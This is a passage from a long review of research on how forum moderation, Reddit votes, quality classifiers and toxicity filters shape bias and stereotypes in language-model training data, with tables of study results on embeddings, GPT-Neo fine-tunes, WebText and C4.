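| 4chan and 8chan | 0.880 | 0.699 | 0.616 | 0.414 | 0.326 | 0.176 |
| Twitter | 0.679 | 0.447 | 0.454 | – | 0.464 | 0.398 |
| Urban Dictionary | 0.509 | 0.436 | 0.582 | 0.361 | 0.282 | 0.244 |
| Wikipedia | 0.435 | 0.347 | 0.669 | 0.500 | 0.234 | 0.169 |
| Google News | 0.293 | 0.209 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0.390 |

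Of the 15 embeddings, the 4chan and 8chan embedding had the highest score for women, 0.880. The Wikipedia embedding had the highest score for LGBTQ people, 0.669, which the researchers found notable because Wikipedia articles should contain the least profanity.

Because the scores are rescaled within each embedding, they can't be compared directly across embeddings. Suppose the cosines in one embedding range from 0.05 to 0.15, and "gay" has a cosine of 0.12, which gives it a score of 0.7. In a second embedding the cosines range from 0.30 to 0.60, and "gay" has 0.45. Its score there is only 0.5, although the word is much closer to profanity. Wikipedia's high score therefore shows that LGBTQ words are closer to swear words than most other group words are in the same embedding, but not that Wikipedia ties LGBTQ people to profanity more closely than 4chan does.

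Some of the LGBTQ scores may also reflect the subject of sex. Many swear words are sexual, and people often write about sexual orientation of any kind in sexual contexts. In another embedding trained largely on Wikipedia, straight people scored 0.762 and LGBTQ people 0.555, a difference that would be hard to explain as hostility toward straight people.

4chan's relatively low score for non-white people is surprising for a site with a reputation for racism, possibly because the test uses polite terms such as "Asian" and "African". If users who insult a group usually refer to it by a slur, the polite terms will appear mainly in calmer sentences. A test built on polite terms could then underestimate racism on the sites where it is most open.

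The new measure had almost no correlation with WEAT, RNSB or ECT on gender, and only a small one with RND. An embedding can therefore associate women with profanity but not especially closely with housework, or the reverse. This supports measuring abuse and stereotypes separately, although both kinds of score depend on the word lists chosen.

Elsafoury and colleagues also compared their scores with surveys of young people's experience of online hate. In the American survey, 61% of LGBTQ people, 60% of people from ethnic minorities and 44% of women reported it. The scores from several embeddings followed a similar order, but those from 4chan and 8chan were highest for women. Each correlation uses only three groups, so it is weak evidence that the scores reflect people's experience. Users of a single site could also abuse a different mix of people than internet users as a whole do.

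Models not trained specifically on abusive forums can also favour offensive descriptions. In *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models* (2023), Elsafoury tested BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on 1,638 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair described the same group, one with a profane or insulting word and the other with a pleasant word. Each model's score is the share of pairs in which it gave the offensive sentence the higher probability, so 0.5 means no preference.

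All three models favoured the offensive sentences for some groups, but not always marginalised ones. BERT scored higher for non-white people (0.580) than for white people (0.501), but lower for LGBTQ people (0.576) than for straight people (0.714) and slightly lower for women (0.476) than for men (0.510). HateBERT's abusive answers are therefore easier to interpret alongside ordinary BERT's results for several groups on the same test. Running HateBERT on these sentence pairs would show whether retraining raised the scores for all groups or mainly for those its training communities attacked.

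### Six communities in one text generator

A better way to compare communities is to start from one model and change only the text used to train it further. Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, did this with GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open text generator with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. They made six copies and fine-tuned each on between 1.5 and 2.8 million pairs of posts and replies from a different source:

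- r/WallStreetBets, a subreddit about trading shares and options
- several cryptocurrency subreddits
- r/NoNewNormal, a subreddit opposed to measures against COVID-19, which Reddit later banned
- posts and comments mentioning COVID-19 from all over Reddit
- Ummah, a Muslim forum
- ChristianChat, a Christian forum

The researchers wrote six templates, such as "What do you think about XYZ?" and "My friends are XYZ", and filled them with words for 15 social groups to make 266 prompts. Each of the seven models, including the original, answered every prompt 50 times, producing 13,300 replies per model. One program scored the sentiment of each reply from −1 to +1, and another scored its toxicity from 0 to 1.

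Communities differ in tone, and a model trained on complaints about a pandemic will give negative replies whatever the prompt. Wald and Pfahler therefore mostly compare groups within each model rather than raw scores between models. The table does the same, using differences between their published average sentiment scores. A positive number means the first group in the heading received more positive replies. The toxicity column is the average for all 15 groups.

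| Model | Toxicity | Christians − Muslims | Christians − Jews | White − Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-Neo | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| ChristianChat | 0.062 | 0.236 | 0.091 | −0.001 |
| Ummah | 0.079 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| COVID-19, all of Reddit | 0.139 | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.159 | 0.038 | −0.031 | −0.013 |
| NoNewNormal | 0.204 | 0.137 | 0.147 | 0.067 |
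| WallStreetBets | 0.403 | 0.007 | −0.137 | 0.026 |

The ChristianChat results show that low toxicity is a poor guide to bias. The model trained on that forum was the least toxic of the six, and barely more toxic than the original, but it had the widest religious gap in the study, with average sentiment of 0.316 for Christians and 0.080 for Muslims. Its average toxicity for Muslims was only 0.061, so a filter for abusive wording would probably not flag most of these replies. The WallStreetBets model was by far the most toxic, yet its sentiment towards Christians and Muslims was almost equal, and slightly negative for both.

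Wald and Pfahler report that nearly every reply from the WallStreetBets model contained abuse or dealt with banning a user from Reddit. Forum text includes arguments and jokes about moderation, and a model can learn to imitate these without becoming more polite.

### The banned forum and the rest of Reddit

The study comes closest to testing a banned community against a broader one when it compares NoNewNormal with general Reddit comments about COVID-19. The results are mixed. Replies about Black people averaged −0.110 in the general COVID model and −0.067 in the NoNewNormal model, so the banned forum looks less hostile by these two numbers alone.

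That conclusion holds only if each model's general tone is ignored. The general model's replies about Black people scored 0.031 lower than its replies about white people, while NoNewNormal's scored 0.067 lower. Against replies about Asian people, the gap was 0.116 for the general model and 0.060 for NoNewNormal, so the order reverses again. The banned forum's model did worse on toxicity. Its replies about Black people averaged 0.245, which was 0.055 above its score for white people, while the general model's averaged 0.144, or 0.009 above.

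Sentiment is also a doubtful measure of hostility in a pandemic. Someone who writes sympathetically that many Black patients have died uses negative words, and a model trained on such comments may repeat them. Wald and Pfahler recommend adding regard, which Sheng and colleagues developed to measure how a sentence portrays its subject.

The religious gaps differ more clearly. The NoNewNormal model's replies were 0.137 more positive about Christians than about Muslims, compared with 0.025 for the general COVID model. But the original GPT-Neo already had a gap of 0.130, so fine-tuning on the banned forum left the gap about the same, while fine-tuning on the broader sample reduced it. Someone who compared only the two fine-tuned models could wrongly conclude that training on NoNewNormal created the gap.

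Training on the banned forum, NoNewNormal, seems to have affected bias involving Jews and Asian people in ways that training on general COVID text did not. The gap between Christians and Jews more than doubled, from 0.064 in the original model to 0.147 in NoNewNormal's, while it shrank in the general COVID model. Wald and Pfahler speculate that people who deny the pandemic are more likely to believe other conspiracy theories, many of them antisemitic. Replies about Asian people were more positive than those about white people by 0.092 in the original model and 0.085 in the general COVID model, but 0.007 less positive in NoNewNormal's. That last difference is tiny, but the change from the original model is among the larger ones in the study.

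These changes are better evidence about the communities' text than about their moderation. Wald and Pfahler did not record what rules each community had or how many comments its moderators removed. NoNewNormal was a single forum with a shared cause, while the general sample contained comments collected by keyword from many forums with different rules, possibly including NoNewNormal. The two models could therefore differ because of the opinions or subjects in the comments, or because of the way the datasets were made.

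Some of the study's other gaps probably come from the scoring programs. All seven models seemed to favour rich people over poor people, with average sentiment scores of 0.427 for rich people and 0.007 for poor people in the original model. But the sentiment program treats "rich" as a positive word and "poor" as a negative one, so repeating the prompt's wording raises or lowers a reply's score regardless of what else the reply says. The toxicity program also reacts to the word "gay", which may help explain why replies about homosexual people had the highest toxicity in every model. Comparing each fine-tuned model with the original only partly corrects for this, because fine-tuning can also change how often a model repeats the prompt.

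### Later experiments

Researchers still train models to imitate particular communities. *RedditPersona* (2026) provides tools for turning Reddit posts into fine-tuning data for different groups of users, and *STEER-BENCH* (2025) uses pairs of contrasting subreddits to test whether a model can adopt a community's views. Other studies look at broader sources. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) adds 4chan text to pretraining, and *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) compares Wikipedia with a general web crawl.

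In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a newer model, Meta's Llama-3, on tweets from six communities they had identified on Twitter. The communities were concerned with diet and body image; one promoted eating disorders, and another criticised diet culture. The researchers chose them partly because Twitter's lax moderation let members speak freely. They trained a separate copy of the model for each community, using up to 10,000 of its tweets.

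The fine-tuned models reproduced their communities' emotional tone and toxicity more closely than an ordinary Llama-3 with 250 example tweets in its prompt. On a screening questionnaire for eating disorders, the model of the community that promoted eating disorders showed a high risk, and the model of the critics showed the lowest. All six communities used the same platform under the same site-wide rules, but their models still differed greatly, so models can differ without differences in site-wide moderation. The study did not measure bias towards social groups such as women or Muslims.

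Even with larger models, researchers need to test the original model as well as the fine-tuned one. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) fine-tuned several large models on books and concluded that the models' biases came mainly from the books rather than from model design. But fine-tuning reduced references to Islam in Llama 3 70B and increased them in Google's Gemini, so the starting model seems to affect at least some results.

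Treating a model as a miniature version of a community is also risky. *Handle with CARE* (2026) tested whether language models could predict how 207 subreddits react to posts. The models came much closer to each community's average attitude and tone when the prompt included information about that community, but most of that improvement disappeared in comparisons of reactions to individual posts. These models were prompted rather than trained on the communities, so a fine-tuned model might do better. But Wald and Pfahler's results are also averages, and an accurate average doesn't guarantee that a model responds as members would.

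### A control for removing toxic text

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used a different form of the control missing from the HateBERT experiment. They trained small models similar to BERT from scratch on 100 million words, mostly from children's books, subtitles, transcribed speech and Wikipedia. Each model took about 30 hours of processor time instead of more than 500, so they could train several on different versions of the corpus.

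Software classified 3.39% of the corpus's sentences as toxic or hateful. In one version of the corpus, the researchers deleted these sentences. In another, they deleted the same number of non-toxic sentences to show the effect of having less text. In a third, a larger language model rewrote the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning. The researchers then measured how often each model gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a matching sentence that contradicted the stereotype.

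Deleting the toxic sentences lowered the stereotype score significantly. Deleting non-toxic sentences harmed the model's language skills about as much but did not reduce bias as much. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from removing toxic text in particular. Rewriting the toxic sentences lowered bias only slightly. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have introduced its own biases. Another possible reason is that a polite version of a sexist sentence still contains the sexist idea.

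This is the strongest evidence among these studies that removing abuse can reduce stereotypes as well as rudeness. It is not a direct test of forum moderation, because the classifiers chose sentences by their wording, whereas moderators also remove spam, off-topic posts and whole threads of replies. The control may also be incomplete, because toxic sentences probably mention social groups more often than randomly chosen ones. Deleting them could therefore weaken a stereotype partly by reducing how often the group appears in the training data. A stricter control would delete non-toxic sentences that mention the same groups equally often.

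## Why moderated text can still teach stereotypes

Rules against hateful remarks mainly remove hostile wording. But a model also learns stereotypes from whom a text mentions, how often and in what role, and moderators seldom have a reason to remove posts over these. Almost any forum would allow "My girlfriend looked amazing in that dress" or "Ask the nurse when she's free". If members often describe women's clothes and rarely men's, a model trained on the forum will associate looks with women, even if every post is polite.

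Moderation can still affect the stereotypes a model learns. Some insults express a stereotype, so deleting them weakens it, and moderators with a broad rule against sexism may also delete polite generalisations about women. How much a stereotype weakens depends on how often it appears in the sentences moderators remove.

### What deletion does to the proportions

Suppose a forum contains 1,000 sentences about women, of which 100 contain an insult and 50 mention looks. It also contains 1,000 sentences about men, of which 20 contain an insult and 10 mention looks. No sentence does both. The moderators delete 90% of the insulting sentences.

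The moderators delete 90 sentences about women, leaving 10 insults in 910 sentences, or 1.1%. They delete 18 about men, leaving 2 insults in 982, or 0.2%. The forum is much more civil, but insults are still about five times as common in sentences about women. Looks are also still mentioned more often for women, in 5.5% of sentences compared with 1.0% for men.

The forum now looks less biased by one measure and slightly more biased by another. The difference between the two insult rates has fallen from 8 percentage points to 0.9, so a model that imitates the forum should insult women far less often. But the co-occurrence measure that Valentini and colleagues recommend uses the ratio of the two rates, which has risen slightly, from 5.0 to 5.4. Embeddings may miss the remaining insults, because their training usually ignores very rare words. If the ten remaining insults to women were all different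 words, a model trained only on words used at least ten times, as the Red Pill model was, might learn none of them.

The ratio changes much only if moderators treat the two groups differently. Roughly,

new ratio ≈ old ratio × (share of insults to women that survive / share of insults to men that survive)

The table shows the percentage of the remaining sentences about each sex that contain an insult or mention looks.

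| Insults removed (women / men) | Insults, women | Insults, men | Looks, women | Looks, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 90% / 90% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| 98% / 90% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| 98% / 50% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| 50% / 90% | 5.3% | 0.2% | 5.3% | 1.0% |

Moderators who remove 90% of insults to men would have to remove about 98% of insults to women to make the rates equal. If they removed 98% of insults to women but only half of those to men, insults would be more than four times as common in sentences about men as in sentences about women. Uneven enforcement like this may be one reason for the negative words about men in Dating Advice. In the last row, moderators overlook half the insults to women, and the ratio of women's rate to men's rises to about 26.

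Mentions of looks hardly change in any row, because the moderators delete none of those sentences. If every mention of looks were part of an insult, removing 90% of insults would cut mentions of looks to 0.5% for women and 0.1% for men. The ratio would still be about five to one, but a model would see few examples of either.

Deletion also reduces the share of these sentences that are about women, from 50% to 48% if moderators remove 90% of all insults. The loss is larger for a group that attracts more abuse. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found a similar side effect in the filters that model developers use to remove harmful documents. The filters reduced harmful content but made vulnerable groups more under-represented in the data.

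### An encyclopedia and a web crawl

In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured hostility and occupational stereotypes separately in BERT models trained on two kinds of text. One was English Wikipedia, where editors review and correct the articles. The other was the English part of CC-100, a corpus drawn from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. At each of four sizes (11, 29, 42 and 110 million parameters), they trained one model on Wikipedia, one on CC-100, and one on both in alternation, giving twelve models.

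For the occupation test, the researchers used sentences such as "she is a nurse" and 28 occupations. They used a version of Kurita and colleagues' log-probability score to measure how much naming the occupation raised the probability of "she" compared with "he". They then compared the size of this gap across models, ignoring which pronoun it favoured.

The gap grew slightly with model size in the Wikipedia models, seemed to shrink in the crawl models, and showed no consistent trend in the models trained on both. "Nurse", "yoga teacher" and "software engineer" had unusually large gaps in models of every type. The researchers based these conclusions on plots of the 28 occupations and did not test the trends for statistical significance, so the evidence that the two sources differ is only suggestive.

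The second test covered about 50 identities, including "Muslim", "Jewish", "elderly" and "gay". The models completed sentences like "Muslim people are ___", and a sentiment classifier scored the 20 most likely words for each sentence. The models trained on crawl text gave the most negative completions, those trained on Wikipedia gave the least negative, and those trained on both fell in between. Larger models tended to be more negative, regardless of the training text.

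The completions make the contrast clearer. The crawl models often supplied "stupid", "sick" and "insane", and could produce "Muslim people are dangerous". The Wikipedia models' negative words included "wrong", "injured" and "wounded". Wikipedia has many articles about wars and accidents, so "wounded" may describe what happened to people rather than express contempt for them. The sentiment scores may therefore understate how much more hostile the crawl models' completions were.

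### Checking the training text

Ali and colleagues also looked for the same patterns in the two corpora. They used the same sentiment classifier to score sentences that mentioned the identity groups. For almost every group, the sentences from the crawl were more negative. This supports the view that the models learned their negativity from the text, though any mistakes the classifier makes about particular groups could affect both sets of scores.

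The researchers compared how often each occupation appeared with masculine and feminine pronouns. The table shows some of their results as z-scores, which measure a difference relative to the variation expected by chance. Positive scores mean the pairing was more typical of the crawl, and negative scores mean it was more typical of Wikipedia.

| Occupation | Masculine pronouns | Feminine pronouns |
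|---|---|---|
| Professor | −4.14 | 1.33 |
| Teacher | −3.37 | 2.47 |
| Nurse | −0.25 | 2.87 |
| Model | −1.00 | −1.64 |
| Physician | −1.16 | −0.16 |

The researchers counted scores beyond about 1.645 in either direction as significant. The score for "model" barely passes that threshold, and with so many occupations compared, a score of that size could easily arise by chance. The scores for "professor" and "teacher" are much harder to attribute to chance. Masculine pronouns were also more typical of Wikipedia for all ten occupations the researchers list, though most of the differences were not significant.

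The crawl also contained stereotypes. "Nurse" and "teacher" appeared with feminine pronouns significantly more often there than in Wikipedia. Wikipedia's stronger occupational bias may therefore come less from stereotypes about women's jobs than from how rarely it mentions women in any job. A model trained mostly on text about male professors, painters and composers could learn to predict "he" whenever a sentence names an occupation. The test ignores the direction of the gap, so it would count this the same way as associating nurses with women and engineers with men.

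### How much of the difference comes from editing

Wikipedia and a web crawl differ in what they cover as well as in how closely people check them. Wikipedia consists of articles about notable subjects, and most of its biographies are about men. A civil biography of a male chemist still adds another "he" near "professor". The crawl includes shops, blogs, news and personal pages, where more of the people mentioned are presumably ordinary teachers and nurses. It also includes pages from strictly moderated sites, so it is a poor stand-in for loosely moderated text.

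Editorial rules may still contribute to the stereotypes that models learn from moderated text. Wikipedia's editors decide who is notable enough for an article, and this has a far more direct effect on how often women appear than a rule against insults does. Some of a community's rules can therefore make its text less balanced even while others make it more polite. To separate the effects of editorial rules from those of genre, researchers could train models on equal numbers of biographies of women and men from each source, or compare Wikipedia with another encyclopedia whose editors apply different standards.

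The models were also small and trained for only 8,000 steps, which made them weaker than the BERT versions developers normally use. Even the largest has less than a tenth of the parameters of GPT-Neo 1.3B, which Wald and Pfahler fine-tuned on six communities. Elsafoury and colleagues' comparison of Wikipedia and Twitter embeddings suggests the same conclusion, but the two corpora also differ in genre.

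Results from BERT, including trends with model size, may not apply to models that write text, such as chatbots. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) describes pairs of models trained on the same data, one to fill in blanks, as BERT does, and the other to predict the next word. When choosing a pronoun, the blank-filling models were much more likely to pick a gender-neutral one. Both types favoured male pronouns, the next-word models slightly more so, and both used female pronouns more often as they grew larger. A model's bias therefore depends partly on its training task.

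### Tracing stereotypes in larger models

Researchers can rarely examine the training text of commercial models, so most of this work uses OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish their training data. In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues studied OLMo 7B and its training corpus, Dolma, which contains about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They took up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in the same sentence as the occupation.

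Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. The researchers gave the model openings such as "On a typical day, the carpenter" and classified each continuation as male or female by its gendered words. The model largely reproduced the pattern in its training text and exaggerated it. On average, the female share for an occupation was 8.5 percentage points lower in the model's writing than in Dolma. The share fell by 15.7 points for farming, fishing and forestry but rose by 2.7 points for cleaning work.

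Some of this exaggeration may come from the researchers' decision to discard any continuation that mentioned both sexes, which could make the model's writing look more one-sided than it was. The match between the training text and the model is less likely to be an artifact of the method, because it held across 23 prompts and four ways of sampling the model's words. None of these counts involved insults, so the pattern would have been there even if every document in Dolma were polite.

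*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found a different pattern in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. The base version, which had received only pretraining, wrote stories about workers whose sex the prompt did not specify. For nearly all of 84 occupations, it made the worker a woman more often than American employment figures would suggest. The two studies used different prompts as well as different models, so the newer training text isn't necessarily the reason for the difference.

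Yet the models still sorted jobs by sex. In a closer study of 15 occupations, covering the base model and three later versions, the odds that a secretary would be a woman were about eight times those for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of those for an artist. How often a model mentions women is therefore partly separate from which roles it gives them, so a developer could correct the frequency and leave most of the sorting by role in place.

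### Changing the text to test the cause

Finding the same pattern in a corpus and a model does not prove that one caused the other. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested the connection by editing a model's pretraining data. They started with a test on which models tend to do better when a pronoun matches the stereotype for a profession, as when "she" refers to a nurse. They then found documents mentioning the professions in one stretch of the data, swapped the gender of the pronouns, and retrained the model on that stretch from the same starting point.

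The results add to earlier evidence that a model's behaviour is linked to which words appear together in its training text. The experiment can show more than a correlation because the original and retrained models differ only in the edited documents. The edits changed ordinary pronouns, which a moderator would have no reason to remove. *Pythia* (2023) describes an earlier experiment that also swapped gendered pronouns during pretraining, without a large loss of accuracy on a general language test.

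However, Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that the documents found by current matching methods do not fully explain a model's biases. Some of the remaining bias could come from documents their search missed, or from text used earlier in the model's training. It could also come from wider patterns that don't involve the profession's name. A model might associate women with caring and caring with nursing, and so predict that a nurse is a woman even if "nurse" and "she" seldom appeared together in its training text.

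Speech translation also gives reason to doubt that models simply copy their training data. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examines models that must choose a masculine or feminine form for words that have no gender in English. Their training data, translated TED talks, used masculine forms more often overall. The models seem to have learned a general preference for masculine forms, since their choices did not closely follow the more common gender for each word. Correcting the balance for a few well-known occupations might therefore do little to reduce the bias for other words.

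Stereotypes are also widespread in recent models. *StereoTales* (2026) reports harmful associations in all 23 models it tested, from ten providers. A quarter of these associations appeared in at least half of the models. The study suggests that shared pretraining data and similar post-training methods are the likely cause of this overlap, but it alone cannot show which matters more.

Models can express stereotypes without any hostility. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) examined short sentences written by language models to find words that appeared unusually often with "woman" or "man". In sentences by Meta's Llama, the words for "woman" included "makeup", "nails", "mirror" and "knitting", while those for "man" included "basketball", "guitar" and "golf", but also "ironing". A forum moderator would probably approve these sentences, and another model trained on them could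 learn the same associations.

### Balancing text without making it polite

If civility and representation are separate properties of a corpus, we should be able to improve representation without removing any abuse. Trhlik and colleagues tried this in a separate experiment with their small models. In their original corpus, male words made up 2.07% of the text and female words 1.03%. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, such as "he baked a cake" for "she baked a cake". This increased the size of the corpus by about 59%.

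The models trained on this balanced corpus had clearly lower stereotype scores. Duplicating the same number of random sentences instead lowered the scores only a little, so the extra length does not explain most of the improvement. The balanced models learned some aspects of language more slowly, but nearly caught up with longer training.

Applied to the invented forum, this method would produce 2,000 sentences about each sex, of which 120 contained an insult and 60 mentioned looks. The insult rate would be 6% for both, the same as the forum's original average, and looks would appear in 3% of sentences about either sex. Both gaps would disappear, but the forum would be no more civil. The model trained on ChristianChat showed the reverse, with little toxicity but the widest gap between Christians and Muslims in its study.

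The two approaches can also help each other. In Trhlik and colleagues' models, deleting toxic sentences reduced stereotypes much more than rewriting them politely did. This fits the arithmetic above, where deleting insults reduces talk about looks only when both occur in the same sentences.

Reversing genders assumes that an equal split is the right target, which is debatable. Most American carpenters are men, so a model that made half of its carpenters women would describe the workforce less accurately, but it might be fairer to a woman who asks for career advice. Gadhia and colleagues use employment figures only for comparison and do not propose that models should match them. Moderators can agree to delete a slur without choosing a target, but a developer who wants to correct how a corpus represents women has to choose one.

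## How forum norms and later filtering shape the training data of large models

A large model learns from trillions of words, so the comments of any one forum make up very little of its corpus. Forums have probably had more influence through their members' votes than through their comments. OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose the web pages that GPT-2 learned from, and other developers have since used pages and posts that Reddit users liked as a standard for judging the rest of the web. Many developers also filter out abuse, which amounts to a second round of moderation, but their filters usually take no account of who wrote a page or sentence, for whom, or under what rules.

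### Reddit votes and WebText

OpenAI built WebText, the training corpus for GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users linked to rather than from their comments. If a member of a dating forum on Reddit posted a link to an article about divorce and other members argued about it, WebText could include the article but not their argument.

OpenAI did not publish WebText, but other researchers built an open copy called OpenWebText. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues examined both in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). The open copy includes a page only if the Reddit post linking to it had a score (karma) of at least 3. A new post starts with one point, so it needed only two more upvotes than downvotes. This rule produced about eight million English documents.

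The same threshold applied in every subreddit, although the voters differed. An article mocking feminists might never reach a score of 3 in a feminist forum, yet pass easily in The Red Pill. The rule therefore let in whatever each community liked, including abuse. Gehman and colleagues also point out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, so the votes overrepresent men's interests.

OpenAI excluded some sexually explicit and offensive subreddits, but when the researchers scored the documents with Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity scorer, 4.3% of WebText counted as toxic, compared with 2.1% of the open copy. The higher figure doesn't show that the exclusions were useless, because the two corpora cover different periods and share only about 29% of their documents. Both percentages are also rough, since the researchers agreed with Perspective on 88% of a sample of 100 documents,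 and errors on that scale could easily change a total of 2% or 4%.

At least 212,000 documents in the open copy of WebText, or about 3%, came from links shared on subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined by the time of the study. These documents were considerably more toxic than the rest. Matching the open copy against WebText showed that GPT-2 was trained on at least 40,000 documents shared in The_Donald and 4,000 shared in r/WhiteRights, a banned white nationalist forum. The true numbers are probably higher, since WebText doesn't record where its links came from.

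OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, four months before Reddit quarantined The_Donald, so the quarantine came too late to affect the corpus. Many of the 40,000 documents shared on The_Donald may be ordinary news articles, and users of other subreddits may have shared them too. The number is better evidence of how much The_Donald's members helped choose GPT-2's training text than of how much hatred that text contained.

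Gehman and colleagues also gave GPT-2 the first halves of about 77,000 sentences that were not toxic and had it continue each one 25 times. For 48% of these openings, at least one continuation was toxic. The figure fell to 23% after further training on non-toxic documents from the open copy and rose to 77% after further training on toxic ones. The toxicity of a model's training text therefore affects the toxicity of its writing, though the experiment did not measure stereotypes.

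### Classifiers that look for good pages

Eight million documents are too few for a larger model, so developers turned to Common Crawl. Much of that archive is spam or broken text. To filter it, they train a program called a quality classifier on two samples, one of pages they consider good and one of ordinary web pages. The classifier learns which words and short phrases are typical of each sample, then scores each new page from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles the good ones.

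The pages chosen as good examples for a filter affect which other pages enter the corpus. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the developers of GPT-3 used Wikipedia, books and pages selected through Reddit links. *The Pile* (2021), a paper on an open corpus of the same name, describes a filter that used only OpenWebText2, a newer collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to.

The Pile's filter involved some chance, so that a page with a low score might still get in. Under its settings, the probability of keeping a page with score s works out to

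P(kept) = 1 / (2 − s)³

A page with a score of 0 had a 12.5% chance of being kept, a page with 0.5 about 30%, and a page with 0.9 about 75%. The filter kept 24% of all pages. A page that closely resembled the pages Reddit users chose was up to eight times as likely to enter the corpus as one that did not resemble them at all, even if nobody had shared either page on Reddit.

A later filter took much of its standard for good text from a single forum. DataComp-LM, an open project for comparing ways to select training data, published a classifier whose "high-quality" examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly machine-written instructions and answers, and r/explainlikeimfive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations of difficult subjects. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that the project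 paired the forum's questions with the answers that members voted highest. The negative examples were random web pages.

One community's votes therefore helped select text from the whole web. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another large corpus, used the same classifier alongside a second one of its own.

It is less clear which of the forum's norms the classifier learned. If rude answers seldom win votes in r/explainlikeimfive, or its moderators remove them, abusive words will be rare among the good examples. The classifier may then give lower scores to abusive pages elsewhere, but it will also give lower scores to pages that differ from the forum's answers in harmless ways. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on the same kinds of examples gave some well-written, informative texts a zero probability of being high quality. The study suggests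 that the classifier had learned to reject news articles and other text not in a question-and-answer format. News reports name many people and their jobs, so losing them could change how often a corpus mentions women in particular roles.

Newer classifiers score documents for educational value, but style also affects the scores. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the same information. All three classifiers they tested scored the rewritten versions higher on average. The change of style alone moved roughly 5% to 7% of documents from rejection to acceptance, depending on the classifier. A sexist argument in encyclopedic prose might therefore pass a filter that rejects the same argument in forum slang.

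### Why quality filters don't remove abuse

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested how well quality filters remove harmful text. They trained one classifier to favour pages resembling Wikipedia and another to favour pages resembling OpenWebText, then applied both to samples from Common Crawl. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful, so the share of flagged sentences rose by about a quarter. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the flagged ones, raising their share by about 6%.

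This result depends on the accuracy of the programs that flagged the sentences, but other evidence supports it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that books scored well for quality but contained much more profanity and sexual content than most other sources. It also found that its quality filter made a model more likely to write toxic text. Text can be well written without being civil, and Reddit users may upvote well-written insults.

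### Word lists

The simplest way to remove abuse is to delete every page that contains a forbidden word. Google did this when it made the C4 corpus from Common Crawl. The list it used was originally written to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. It includes slurs, but also ordinary words such as "sex".

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. They grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents by topic and found that only 31% belonged to largely sexual groups, while other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of deleted pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual,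 including some that discussed same-sex marriage.

Deleting pornography could weaken a model's association between "lesbian" and sex, which many developers would welcome. But if the filter also deletes pages about marriage, the model has fewer chances to learn about lesbians in other contexts. The effect on association bias depends on which kind of page the filter removes more often, and the study did not measure this.

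The list also deleted 42% of documents that software classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. The software was trained to recognise dialects in tweets, so it may have misclassified many longer web pages, but the gap is still large. Dodge and colleagues note that a word's offensiveness depends on who uses it. Moderators of a forum for Black users can allow a reclaimed slur but remove it when an outsider uses it as an insult, whereas the word list treats both uses the same way.

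Even after this filtering, C4 contained more positive language about some groups than others. Among the positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles, but there was no gap in articles from Al Jazeera, a news network based in Qatar. A question-answering model built on C4 showed the same bias, though the researchers did not prove that the corpus caused it. The example shows that a word list can do little about prejudice in ordinary language.

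### Toxicity filters and mentions of women

Many developers now use classifiers to find toxic text. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, describes removing the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. For Chinese, the classifier's training data included comments labelled for sexism. A fixed percentage is easy to apply, but it doesn't depend on how much of the text is toxic. If only 2% of the documents in a language were toxic, at least three fifths of the deleted documents would be harmless, however accurate the scores.

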